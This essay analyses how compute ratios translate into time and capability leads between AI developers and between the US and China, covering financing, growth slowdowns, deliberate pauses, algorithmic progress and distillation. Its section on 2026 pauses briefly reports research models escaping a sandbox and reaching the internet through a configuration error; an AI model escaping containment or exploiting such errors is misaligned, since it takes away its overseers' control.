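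Lenders have so far been willing to fund spending that exceeds revenue, even for a young company. Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American infrastructure in November 2025, when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for this investment. A separate company borrowed $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years, and five project companies borrowed another $15.2 billion for data centres. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on frontier compute in the near term.

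The terms of the deals are less reassuring, because Anthropic borrowed largely on the credit of its suppliers. Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion of the chip debt, and lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of it. They wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee, partly because those lenders are repaid last. Google gave similar support for the data centres. Both suppliers profit from the construction and would also suffer if demand fell. The financing works as long as lenders trust Broadcom and Google, and doesn't show how much they would lend to AI companies alone.

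Lenders already treat the large companies differently from one another. Globes reports that Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds at the end of October and received orders for about $115 billion. In the same week, the rating agency S&P lowered the outlook for Meta's credit rating from stable to negative. S&P expects Meta's spending to exceed its cash flow by $71 billion in 2027, and expects Meta to cover its whole 2028 shortfall with debt. Meta disputes the assessment and plans to raise up to $97.5 billion by selling shares.

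The leading labs' compute growth will be hardest to sustain once they can no longer take compute from others. To keep growing 4x a year, they would then need the whole industry's compute to grow 4x a year. Epoch AI calculates that this would require AI capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. One trillion dollars is almost 1% of the world's economic output, so two doublings would bring spending close to 4%. Epoch thinks such growth in spending would be feasible only if AI made the economy grow dramatically faster.

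Growth in the world's stock of compute would slow gradually even if annual spending on chips stopped growing after 2026. If 33 million H100e are added in 2026, chip performance per dollar keeps improving 1.35x a year, and no old chips are retired, the stock would still grow about 1.8x in 2027, 1.6x in 2028 and 1.5x in 2029.

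## What a slowdown does to the lead, and why it matters who slows

Slower growth at the frontier lengthens the leader's time lead only if the follower slows too. If only the leader slows, its lead shrinks and eventually disappears.

### Four cases from one starting point

Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute and both have been growing 5x a year, so both leads are 17 months. From today, growth drops to 2x a year for one side or both and stays there. All leads in the table are in months.

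| Who slows to 2x | Date | Compute ratio | Backward lead | Forward lead | Shortcut conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | any date | 10 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Both | first day | 10 | 17 | 40 | 40 |
| Both | after two years | 10 | 31 | 40 | 40 |
| Only the follower | first day | 10 | 17 | 40 | 17 |
| Only the follower | after two years | 63 | 31 | 72 | 31 |
| Only the leader | first day | 10 | 17 | 17 | 40 |
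| Only the leader | after two years | 1.6 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

If both sides slow from 5x to 2x growth a year, the ratio stays at 10. The follower still needs 3.3 doublings to reach the leader's present level, but each doubling now takes a year instead of five months, so the forward lead immediately jumps to 40 months. The backward lead rises more slowly, because the follower is growing 2x a year through levels the leader passed while growing 5x a year. It increases by 6.8 months every year until it reaches 40 months after about 3.3 years, when the follower reaches the level the leader had on the day of the slowdown.

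If only the follower slows, the ratio grows 2.5x a year and the forward lead grows by almost 16 months a year. For the first 3.3 years, the backward lead is the same as when both sides slow, because it depends on the leader's past growth and the follower's present growth.

If only the leader slows, the follower catches up after ln 10 / (ln 5 − ln 2) = 2.5 years. The forward lead starts to shrink at once, but the backward lead stays at 17 months for the first 17 months. By then the ratio has dropped to 2.7, and the follower needs seven more months to reach the leader's level at that point. The backward lead then falls to zero over the next 13 months.

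The shortcut conversion performs worst when only the leader slows. On the first day of the slowdown, it gives a lead of 40 months, more than double the lead before the slowdown, even though the lead has begun to shrink.

If the leader's compute growth slows to 2x a year and the follower's only to 3x, the forward lead rises at once from 17 months to 25, then shrinks by 4.4 months a year. It is back to 17 months in less than two years and gone after 5.7 years. The leader's gain lasts only if the follower slows at least as much.

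### Which side meets which limit

Some limits on growth depend on a developer's size. Epoch AI's essay on construction times estimates that each tenfold increase in compute investment adds about a year to project time. A follower with a tenth of the leader's investment would therefore build faster than the leader does now. If size alone determined growth, the follower would repeat the leader's path after a fixed delay. Both leads would stay constant, and the ratio would fall.

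In the essay's forecast, OpenAI's compute investment grows from $15 billion in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2035. A follower that had $1.5 billion in 2025 and took the same path would be 35 months behind in both years, but the ratio would fall from 10 to about 2.4 because the leader would be growing only about 1.3x a year by 2035.

Electricity is more likely to slow the United States than China. China has produced more energy than the United States since 2010, according to *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026). The historian Chris Miller told Ostrovsky that energy is the AI input in which America is least competitive. Total energy production is only a rough guide, because a data centre needs a connection and spare generating capacity at its own site. But China also needs far less power for AI. At the world average of about two-thirds of a kilowatt per H100e, the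 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate would draw about 2 gigawatts. China's less efficient chips would raise that figure, but even twice as much power would supply only about four sites the size of the largest American one. A power shortage would therefore affect the United States first, and could slow it without slowing China.

Capital is also unlikely to be holding China back at present. Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, said in July 2024 that money had "never been the problem" and that the bans on chip shipments were. His remark is more than two years old and describes one company. The big American technology companies, by contrast, are now investing more than their businesses generate in cash, but investors have kept funding the AI developers. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic raised $81 billion in its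 initial public offering on 19 November, the largest on record. That would pay for two years of compute at its third-quarter spending rate, or slightly less than one year if spending keeps quadrupling.

Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told Ostrovsky that limited access to advanced chips had been the main constraint on Chinese AI. Meanwhile, Nvidia expects its revenue to keep growing even without data-centre compute sales to China. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that the company expects about $130 billion in the quarter that ends in January, 12% more than in the previous one. Nvidia has also secured components far ahead, raising its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of memory contracts that run for several years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates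 $20 billion* (2026).

The two countries face different limits, so a slowdown in one does not imply a slowdown in the other. The effect on the lead depends on which country's compute grows faster under its own limit. If export controls worked perfectly, Chinese chipmakers could still grow China's stock of compute by about 1.4x a year. The world's stock, most of which is American, would grow about 1.8x in 2027 and 1.5x in 2029 even if spending on chips stopped rising after 2026. On those figures, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would keep growing until the end of the decade, even as growth at the frontier slowed.

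But the margin is narrow and depends on export controls. If smuggled chips and rented compute raised China's compute growth to 2x a year while American spending stayed flat, China's compute would grow faster than America's from 2027 and the lead would start to shrink. An American slowdown could also increase China's supply, since chip and memory makers with fewer American orders would have more reason to sell elsewhere.

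American companies share a power grid, a chip supplier and many of the same investors, so a slowdown is more likely to affect all of them. OpenAI's estimated 2025 lead over Anthropic, a little over three months at 3x annual growth, would have been nine months if both companies' compute had been growing 1.5x a year.

### Steady additions and plateaus

Compute can grow by a constant amount each year rather than a constant factor, as it does when a chip factory runs at full capacity and never expands. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and adds 50 a year, while the follower has 10 and adds 5. The ratio stays at 10. The leader had 10 units 1.8 years ago, so the backward lead is 1.8 years. The follower needs 90 more units to reach the leader's present level, which will take 18 years.

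Both leads lengthen as well. After two years the leader has 200 units and the follower 20, so the backward lead is 3.6 years and the forward lead is 36 years. The shortcut conversion fails here because a stock that grows by steady additions has no single growth factor. The leader's stock doubled over the past year, from 50 to 100, and using that factor gives a lead of 3.3 years. It will grow 1.5x over the coming year, and using that factor gives 5.7 years.

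China's compute growth over the next few years may be closer to linear than exponential. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei's output will hardly rise between 2026 and 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese memory. Suppose China has 2.8 million H100e, the leader has nine times as much, about 25 million, and Chinese chipmakers add 1.1 million in the first year.

| Chinese compute after the first year | Time to reach 25 million H100e |
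|---|---|
| Keeps growing 1.4x a year | 6.5 years |
| Keeps adding 1.1 million a year | 20 years |

Both rows have the same first year, so one year of data cannot show which path China is on. Neither row is a forecast. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese factories, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 alone, and China would reach 25 million within about five years. The forward lead therefore depends mostly on how fast Chinese factories can expand after 2028, which nobody knows.

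If additions stay steady, a compute stock eventually levels off because owners retire old chips. If the two sides in the first example retire every chip after six years, the leader's stock will level off at 300 units and the follower's at 30. The follower will never reach the 100 units that the leader has today, so the forward lead is infinite. The ratio will still be 10, but the backward lead will reach 5.4 years when the follower levels off and then grow by a year every year.

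If the follower instead levelled off at 120 units, it would eventually reach the leader's present level, but the forward lead would become infinite when the leader passed 120. A forward lead can therefore go from finite to infinite without a sudden change in either side's compute.

### A deliberate halt

A government or a company might also stop adding compute on purpose. If the leader's compute stops growing, the forward lead shrinks by one month every month, however fast the follower grows, because the level the follower has to reach is fixed. With a ratio of 10 and a follower that grows 5x a year, the leader loses its 17-month lead in 17 months. The backward lead doesn't show this loss in advance, because it stays at 17 months until the follower catches up and then drops to zero.

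A halt shortens the leader's forward lead by the same number of months against any follower, but the loss matters less when the lead is long. A leader with nine times the compute of a follower whose compute grows 1.4x a year has a forward lead of 78 months. A one-year halt would reduce that lead to 66 months and the ratio from 9 to 6.4. If the leader's compute had been tripling each year before the halt, its backward lead would grow from 24 months to 32 over that year, even though the leader had added no compute.

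A one-time cut in compute is a milder measure. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American companies could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than most people expect, because each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. Halving the leader's compute shortens the forward lead by one doubling time of the follower. Against a follower growing 5x a year, a tenfold lead would fall from 17 months to 12. Against one growing 2x a year, it would fall from 40 months to 28, a bigger loss in months but the same fraction of the lead.

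A developer can also slow its research without reducing its total compute. Parrack defines pacing as running research below its maximum speed, for example by capping research compute, while a company continues to serve customers. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research, the United States could match that amount and still have about 17 times as much compute left for other uses as China would. This would be harder for a single company than for the country as a whole, because by Parrack's estimate a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. That ratio is a forward lead of nine months if the Chinese lab's compute grows 5x a year and 14 months if it grows 2.9x a year.

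### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 two American developers paused training, but neither is known to have stopped buying or renting chips. OpenAI paused its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again in September after another research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and restarted on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

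Anthropic then delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

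Chip sales kept rising through OpenAI's pauses. In the quarter ending 25 October, Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 21% from the previous quarter, according to Tom's Hardware. Revenue is weak evidence about the effect of a pause, because customers order chips long before they receive them. Nvidia's supply commitments are better evidence, because the company is unlikely to have increased them by $111 billion in three months if it expected customers to cut orders.

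OpenAI was also short of compute at the time. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported in September that heavy use of GPT-6 Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position can use any chips freed by pausing a training run to serve customers.

A delayed run may also be larger when it starts. If Anthropic's compute grows 4x a year, as its spending has, the company will have about 17% more of it after six weeks. A run that used the same share of that compute for the same number of days would be 17% larger than the run originally planned. At the trend of 5x a year in training runs, 17% is about five weeks of growth, so in training compute, the larger run would make up for most of the delay. Anthropic would recover this much only if it could use the extra chips without changing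 its plans for the run. If a leader's compute instead stopped growing for six weeks, a tenfold ratio over a follower growing 5x a year would fall to 8.3, and the forward lead would shrink by the full six weeks.

In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project modelled a six-week delay in pretraining while other research continued. It postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer. In the same model, requiring a company to wait 14 days before using each new AI model for AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks. These are forecasts from a model, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But they fit the rest of the evidence, since Anthropic kept its chips and its researchers.

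### Amodei's extra year or two

Slowing down for one or two years would be a much larger step than these pauses. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers used the time well. The essay also argued that coordinated pacing could provide this time without giving up America's lead.

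That depends on the follower's growth. Suppose for simplicity that the critical level is a fixed amount of compute, 25 times what the leader has now, and ignore better algorithms and copying. At 5x a year, the leader gets there in two years. Slowing to 2.9x a year would make it three years, and slowing to 2.2x would make it four. A follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute needs to multiply its compute by 250 to reach the same level.

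| Follower's growth a year | Follower reaches the critical level after | Longest delay that keeps the leader first |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | 3.4 years | 17 months |
| 4x | 4.0 years | 24 months |
| 2.9x | 5.2 years | 38 months |
| 2x | 8.0 years | 72 months |

If the follower's compute grows 5x a year, the leader could take one extra year to reach the critical level and still get there first. If the leader took two extra years, the follower would get there about seven months earlier. The leader could take two extra years and stay ahead only if the follower's compute grew less than 4x a year. At 2.9x, Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese training runs up to January 2025, the leader would still arrive 14 months before the follower after a two-year delay.

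Amodei's plan includes measures to keep the follower slow. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restricting the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and improving protection against model theft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again combined cooperation with China on safety with "holding the line on export controls", and rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. These controls make the second year in the table feasible.

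Some of the plan's critics think a year or two is far too short. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, and that the United States therefore needs an agreement under which China slows too. Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI complained that it had to make safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and Siddiqui reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed coordinating a pause with them. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes any slowdown because he thinks the United States must keep its lead.

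## From a lead in compute to a lead in capability

Developers improve their models by adding compute and by finding algorithms that need less of it. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying compute by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new training method reaches the same performance with a third of the operations, effective compute triples without any new chips. Algorithmic progress changes the time lead that a compute ratio represents, because a rival can learn an algorithm more easily than it can buy a restricted chip.

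### Shared algorithms and the length of the lead

Suppose that both sides always use the same algorithms, and that these improve by a factor A every year. The ratio of effective compute is then the same as the compute ratio R, but effective compute grows by G × A a year instead of G. If both sides grow equally and steadily, the time lead in effective compute is

**T = ln R / (ln G + ln A)**

Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year and compute grows 5x, so effective compute grows 15x a year. At that rate, a tenfold compute ratio represents a lead of ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months, instead of the 17 months implied by compute growth alone.

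| Compute growth | Algorithmic progress | Growth of effective compute | Time lead for a tenfold ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | none | 5x | 17 months |
| 2x a year | none | 2x | 40 months |
| 5x a year | 3x a year | 15x | 10 months |
| 2x a year | 3x a year | 6x | 15 months |
| 2x a year | 1.6x a year | 3.2x | 24 months |

If both sides' compute growth slows from 5x to 2x a year and algorithms keep improving 3x a year, the lead in effective compute lengthens only from 10 months to 15. In the last row, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth. Since ln 2 is 43% of ln 5, the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency also falls to 43% of its old value, which takes annual improvement from 3x to 1.6x. The lead becomes 24 months, 2.3 times as long as before. The lead in compute alone grows by the same multiple, from 17 months to 40. The effect of a slowdown on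 a capability lead depends on whether algorithms can keep improving as quickly when compute growth slows. As with compute alone, the forward lead changes at once and the backward lead takes time to follow.

Shared algorithmic progress also reduces the effect of unequal growth. Under Epoch AI's preferred trends for Chinese and other training runs, the forward lead in compute grows by 5.7 months a year. With shared algorithmic progress of 3x a year, the forward lead in effective compute grows by 2.8 months a year.

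Without shared algorithms, the lead is longer. Suppose the follower has to discover every algorithm itself, and discovery depends only on the compute a developer spends on experiments. The follower's compute repeats the leader's path 17 months later, so its algorithms do too, and the lead in effective compute is also 17 months. If the follower instead learns each algorithm six months after the leader discovers it, the lead is 13 months.

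The 3x figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the measured progress may also come from better data and from a few methods that save more compute in larger training runs. These methods help the leader more even when both sides know them, so two sides with the same knowledge may still differ in efficiency.

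### Why algorithms might slow with compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a reason to expect the proportional slowdown. They work with the time horizon, a measure by the AI testing organisation METR. It is the length of software task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The model has two equations:

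**Y = F(A × C)**

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

Y is the time horizon, C the compute used for training, E the compute used for experiments and A the efficiency of algorithms. The function F, whose shape is unspecified at first, turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation is a standard economic model of how research produces ideas. More experimental compute speeds up discovery, and because β is positive, each further percentage gain in efficiency gets harder as algorithms improve.

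Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, that fraction settles at a constant value, which requires its top and bottom to grow at the same rate:

**g_A = (λ/β) × g_E**

Algorithmic progress is therefore proportional to the growth of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that the adjustment is half complete within months at the current rate of compute growth, and somewhat later in a slowdown. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, effective compute grows at (1 + λ/β)g. The time horizon grows at this rate times an elasticity, the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

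Since the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, the elasticity must also have been constant, which makes F a power law. If F stays a power law, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. With the paper's elasticity of 0.454 and a λ/β of 0.95 from earlier work on OpenAI, compute growth of 5x a year would double the horizon about every six months, close to METR's estimate of seven.

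To test whether the elasticity is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models that used the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, drawn from two open families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred horizons for the Qwen models from benchmark scores. Then they fitted one common slope to 30 data points, allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

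The largest models fell somewhat below the line. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, which wastes compute in the largest model. Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), which raised the R² to 0.949. The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the researchers do not consider it decisive because it includes only two model families and part of the largest models' shortfall remained.

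The test also bears only on the first equation. Because it holds algorithms fixed, it shows how compute turns into capability but not whether a shortage of compute would slow the discovery of algorithms. That second link determines which figure in the table above applies, 15 months or 24. The historical data can't settle it either, because compute growth was steady throughout.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending in their forecast, which show growth slowing from about 2028. At 50% reliability, AI would complete one-month tasks in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay for one-month tasks would be seven years. Harder milestones would be delayed more because more of the progress toward them would happen during the slowdown. If the elasticity also declines as compute grows, which fits the Llama and Qwen data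 slightly better (an R² of 0.972), one-week tasks would arrive seven years late rather than two.

The same proportionality applies to a lead. If both sides' compute growth fell from 5x to 2.2x a year, which halves the exponential growth rate, a steady seven-month lag in time horizon would eventually become 14 months.

The model treats compute as the only input to research, so extra researchers, human or AI, contribute nothing. This deliberately excludes self-sustaining software progress, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. When Whitfill and colleagues added human staff, whose number at OpenAI has grown 1.6x a year, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That check does not cover AI researchers, whose number could grow much faster.

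Evidence since November 2025 fits the proportional rule poorly. By the summer of 2026, according to scaling01, time horizons in software engineering were doubling about every four months. Under the rule, cutting the doubling time from seven months to four would require compute growth to rise from 5x a year to about 17x, and no measure of chips, spending or training runs shows that much acceleration.

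Part of the speed-up may come from a change in how companies use their compute. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American firms now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. That share can't rise tenfold again, so compute for reinforcement learning can eventually grow only as fast as the total. The recent speed-up is therefore consistent with the prediction that a long compute slowdown will slow capabilities, but it shows that capabilities can depart from the trend in total compute for two years or more.

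### How far behind the follower's models are

The capability lag is the backward lead measured in model performance instead of compute. Epoch AI calculates it with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score and counts the time since the best American model last scored that or less. It treats scores within one point as equal. The lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

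That calculation uses models released up to December 2025, when no Chinese model had passed the 147 that OpenAI's o3 scored on its release in April 2025. Chinese models have since passed that score. scaling01 estimates a score of about 156 for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, and puts it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier. Fitted trend lines give a backward lag of 6.1 months. The forward lag is longer. On the same trends, Chinese models would match Mythos Preview 11 months after its release.

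Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, while the leading American ones are closed. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is therefore a similar measure, and it has been shorter. Epoch AI earlier estimated it at three months. From January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that it averaged four months, or 8 ECI points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

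Evaluators disagree on whether the lag between American and Chinese models is growing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older, and concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that Artificial Analysis's independent index shows a fairly constant gap. Britain's AI Security Institute put Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

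Some of the disagreement comes from what each evaluator tests. The American centre found DeepSeek's model nearly level with the best American ones in mathematics, but much weaker in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development. The British figures cover only cyber tasks.

The newest comparisons are from late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate that Zhipu AI's GLM 5.3 trails Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months, and suggests that the lag could widen to nine months.

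These lags may be too short. They are measured from public release dates, and ChinaTalk adds about two months because American companies often keep their best models internal for a while, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Public benchmarks may also make the follower look closer than it is, since developers can tune their models to tests they can see. *How far behind are open models*, by the developers of the WeirdML benchmark, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It cautions that outside companies sometimes host open models badly, which would make the gap on private benchmarks look too large.

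### Why the lag is shorter than the compute ratio implies

If effective compute grows 15x a year, it grows 15^(7/12), or about 5x, in seven months, so the average Chinese lag of seven months corresponds to about a fivefold gap in effective compute. Most estimates of the gap in actual compute are larger. ChinaTalk reports an IFP estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, including compute that the Chinese labs rent abroad. At 15x a year, that ratio corresponds to a 12-month lead. IFP's own conversion, which uses the historical relation between compute and capability, gives 13 months.

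The size of the shortfall depends on the figures used. Adding ChinaTalk's two extra months for unreleased models makes the lag nine months and the effective gap almost eightfold, which is close to a tenfold compute ratio. Parrack's estimate that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart would imply a lag of less than six months, so there would be no shortfall. But if the ratio is 10 or 16, Chinese labs must be getting more capability from each unit of compute.

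Labs with less compute may invent better algorithms because they have to. Epoch AI, in its April article, doubts that this gives them a net advantage. Testing whether a method works at scale takes compute, and richer labs pay researchers more. Early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

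Followers can also copy methods that a leader has shown to work. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, and several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But leaders copy too, especially from followers that publish their models. Even a follower that knew a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep advancing during that time.

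Company accounts allow a rough check on how much compute a follower can save by copying. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the runs that produced OpenAI's released models took only 9.6% of its R&D compute spending in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. A follower that learned everything from the leader could skip those costs, which would almost completely offset a tenfold compute gap. Final runs should then take up a much larger share of the follower's spending.

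Final runs took 22.6% of research compute at the Chinese developer MiniMax and 12.3% at Zhipu AI, according to figures from their stock-market listings. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. Each company still used more than three-quarters of its research compute outside final runs, so copying had not removed the need to experiment. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies.

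Epoch AI finds distillation the most convincing explanation. The term is now used loosely to mean training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation saves compute because a developer without a stronger model to learn from has to rely on reinforcement learning, which takes many failed attempts to produce useful training data. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) uses the term "adversarial distillation" for unauthorised large-scale extraction from American systems for a foreign rival. Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

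IFP estimates that distillation lets the follower recover about 6.5 months of the 13-month lead that the compute ratio should provide. At 15x growth a year, this is equivalent to multiplying the follower's effective compute by about four. Epoch AI similarly guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. Neither estimate rests on much data. In Epoch AI's comparison, distilling DeepSeek's R1 into smaller Qwen models reduced the compute needed by a factor of several on a science benchmark and by a factor of a hundred or more on a mathematics benchmark, but such gains can't hold for every skill.

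Distillation also works less well on smaller models. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition test, while its distilled versions ranged from 72.6% at 32 billion parameters to 28.9% at 1.5 billion. Epoch AI adds that reasoning across many kinds of task probably also needs large-scale reinforcement learning, which distillation alone can't replace.

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks the effect of distillation has been overstated. Outputs from frontier models are an efficient way to start a model off in reasoning, in his view, but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the benefits "very jagged". A lab can gain a great deal in an area where it has no training pipeline, but most distillation merely cleans and refines existing data. Anthropic, by contrast, attributes the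 short Chinese lag to distillation and to loopholes in the export controls. It has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the models that its rivals distil and lobbies for tighter controls.

Anthropic and OpenAI are unintentionally testing these views by hiding their models' full reasoning and trying to detect bulk collection of outputs. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now obtain 90% to 99% less data, though it expects them to find ways around the new measures. If IFP is right and the measures keep working, the Chinese lag should lengthen by several months over the next year or so, whereas it should barely change if Beren is right.

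The result will be hard to interpret for two reasons. Coding skills remain relatively easy to copy, because developers can still see the code that American models write and the tools those models use, and can check the code by running tests. The November rule on rented chips took effect in the same season, so a longer lag in 2027 could come from either cause.

The simplest explanation for the fairly stable capability lag is that the training-compute gap grew only modestly up to the spring of 2026, as Epoch AI also found. This does not explain why the lag is as short as it is. Copying and distillation explain that better, and measurement error probably accounts for some of it.

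### AI that speeds up AI research

A company can use its own best models to write code, run experiments and look for better algorithms. A leader has better models and more chips to run them on, so it gains more from this than a follower. In April, Epoch AI described the gains as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. The capability gap could then widen even if the compute ratio stayed the same. The Decoder reports that Chinese developers also say their models speed up their research, so whether the gap widens depends on how much more the leader's research speeds up than theirs.

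Suppose the leader's AI researchers double its rate of algorithmic progress, from 3x to 9x a year, while the follower doesn't get the new algorithms and continues to improve its own by 3x a year. If both sides' compute grows 5x a year, the leader's effective compute grows 45x a year and the follower's 15x. The forward lead then grows by 4.9 months a year, even though the compute ratio stays the same. If the leader's algorithmic progress rises only to 4x a year, the forward lead grows by 1.3 months a year.

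If the algorithms spread to the follower immediately, both sides' effective compute grows 45x a year, and a tenfold ratio is a lead of about 7 months instead of 10. The leader still has ten times the effective compute, but each month contains more progress. An acceleration that spreads therefore shortens the lead in months, the opposite of a slowdown's effect, while one that stays secret lengthens the forward lead.

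Secrecy has become easier as companies keep more of their best models internal. A follower can't distil a model it can't query, and it learns little about a method its rival has never described. But when companies release the models that AI researchers helped to build, distillers can capture some of the gains. The leader's advantage therefore depends mainly on how the delay between internal use and release compares with the time the leader needs for its next improvement.

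### When the performance gap shrinks and the compute gap grows

A growing lead in compute, or even in months, need not mean a growing difference in performance. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer whose spending on compute grows 3.6x a year with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on every model. Both benefit from the same improvements in chips (1.4x a year) and algorithms (2.8x a year). The leader's effective compute therefore grows 14x a year and the follower's 3.9x. For the loss of a model trained with compute C, the researchers use a fitted scaling law:

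**L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7**

As C grows, the loss approaches a floor of 1.7 that no amount of compute can lower. The leader gets close to the floor sooner, and from then on it has little left to gain while the follower keeps improving. The gap in loss peaks after

**t = ln[ln(14) / ln(3.9)] / (0.155 × ln 3.6)**, about 3.3 years.

With their equations, the gap in loss, the compute ratio and the backward lead develop as follows:

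| Years since both spent $1,000 | Compute ratio | Gap in loss | Backward lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 6 months |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.20 | 19 months |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 | 58 months |

Between the second and third rows, the leader's compute advantage grows almost 5,000-fold and its lead in time triples, yet its advantage in predicting text falls by more than half. When the gap in loss peaks depends on the scaling law's exponent. With an older scaling law whose exponent is 0.057, it peaks after nine to ten years instead of 3.3. If the leader's investment stops growing after five years, the gap changes little, because by then extra compute barely reduces loss.

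Reported benchmark scores have converged in a similar way. According to The Next Web (2026), Stanford University's AI Index found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7% by March 2026. The Chinese lag in months did not shrink comparably over those years.

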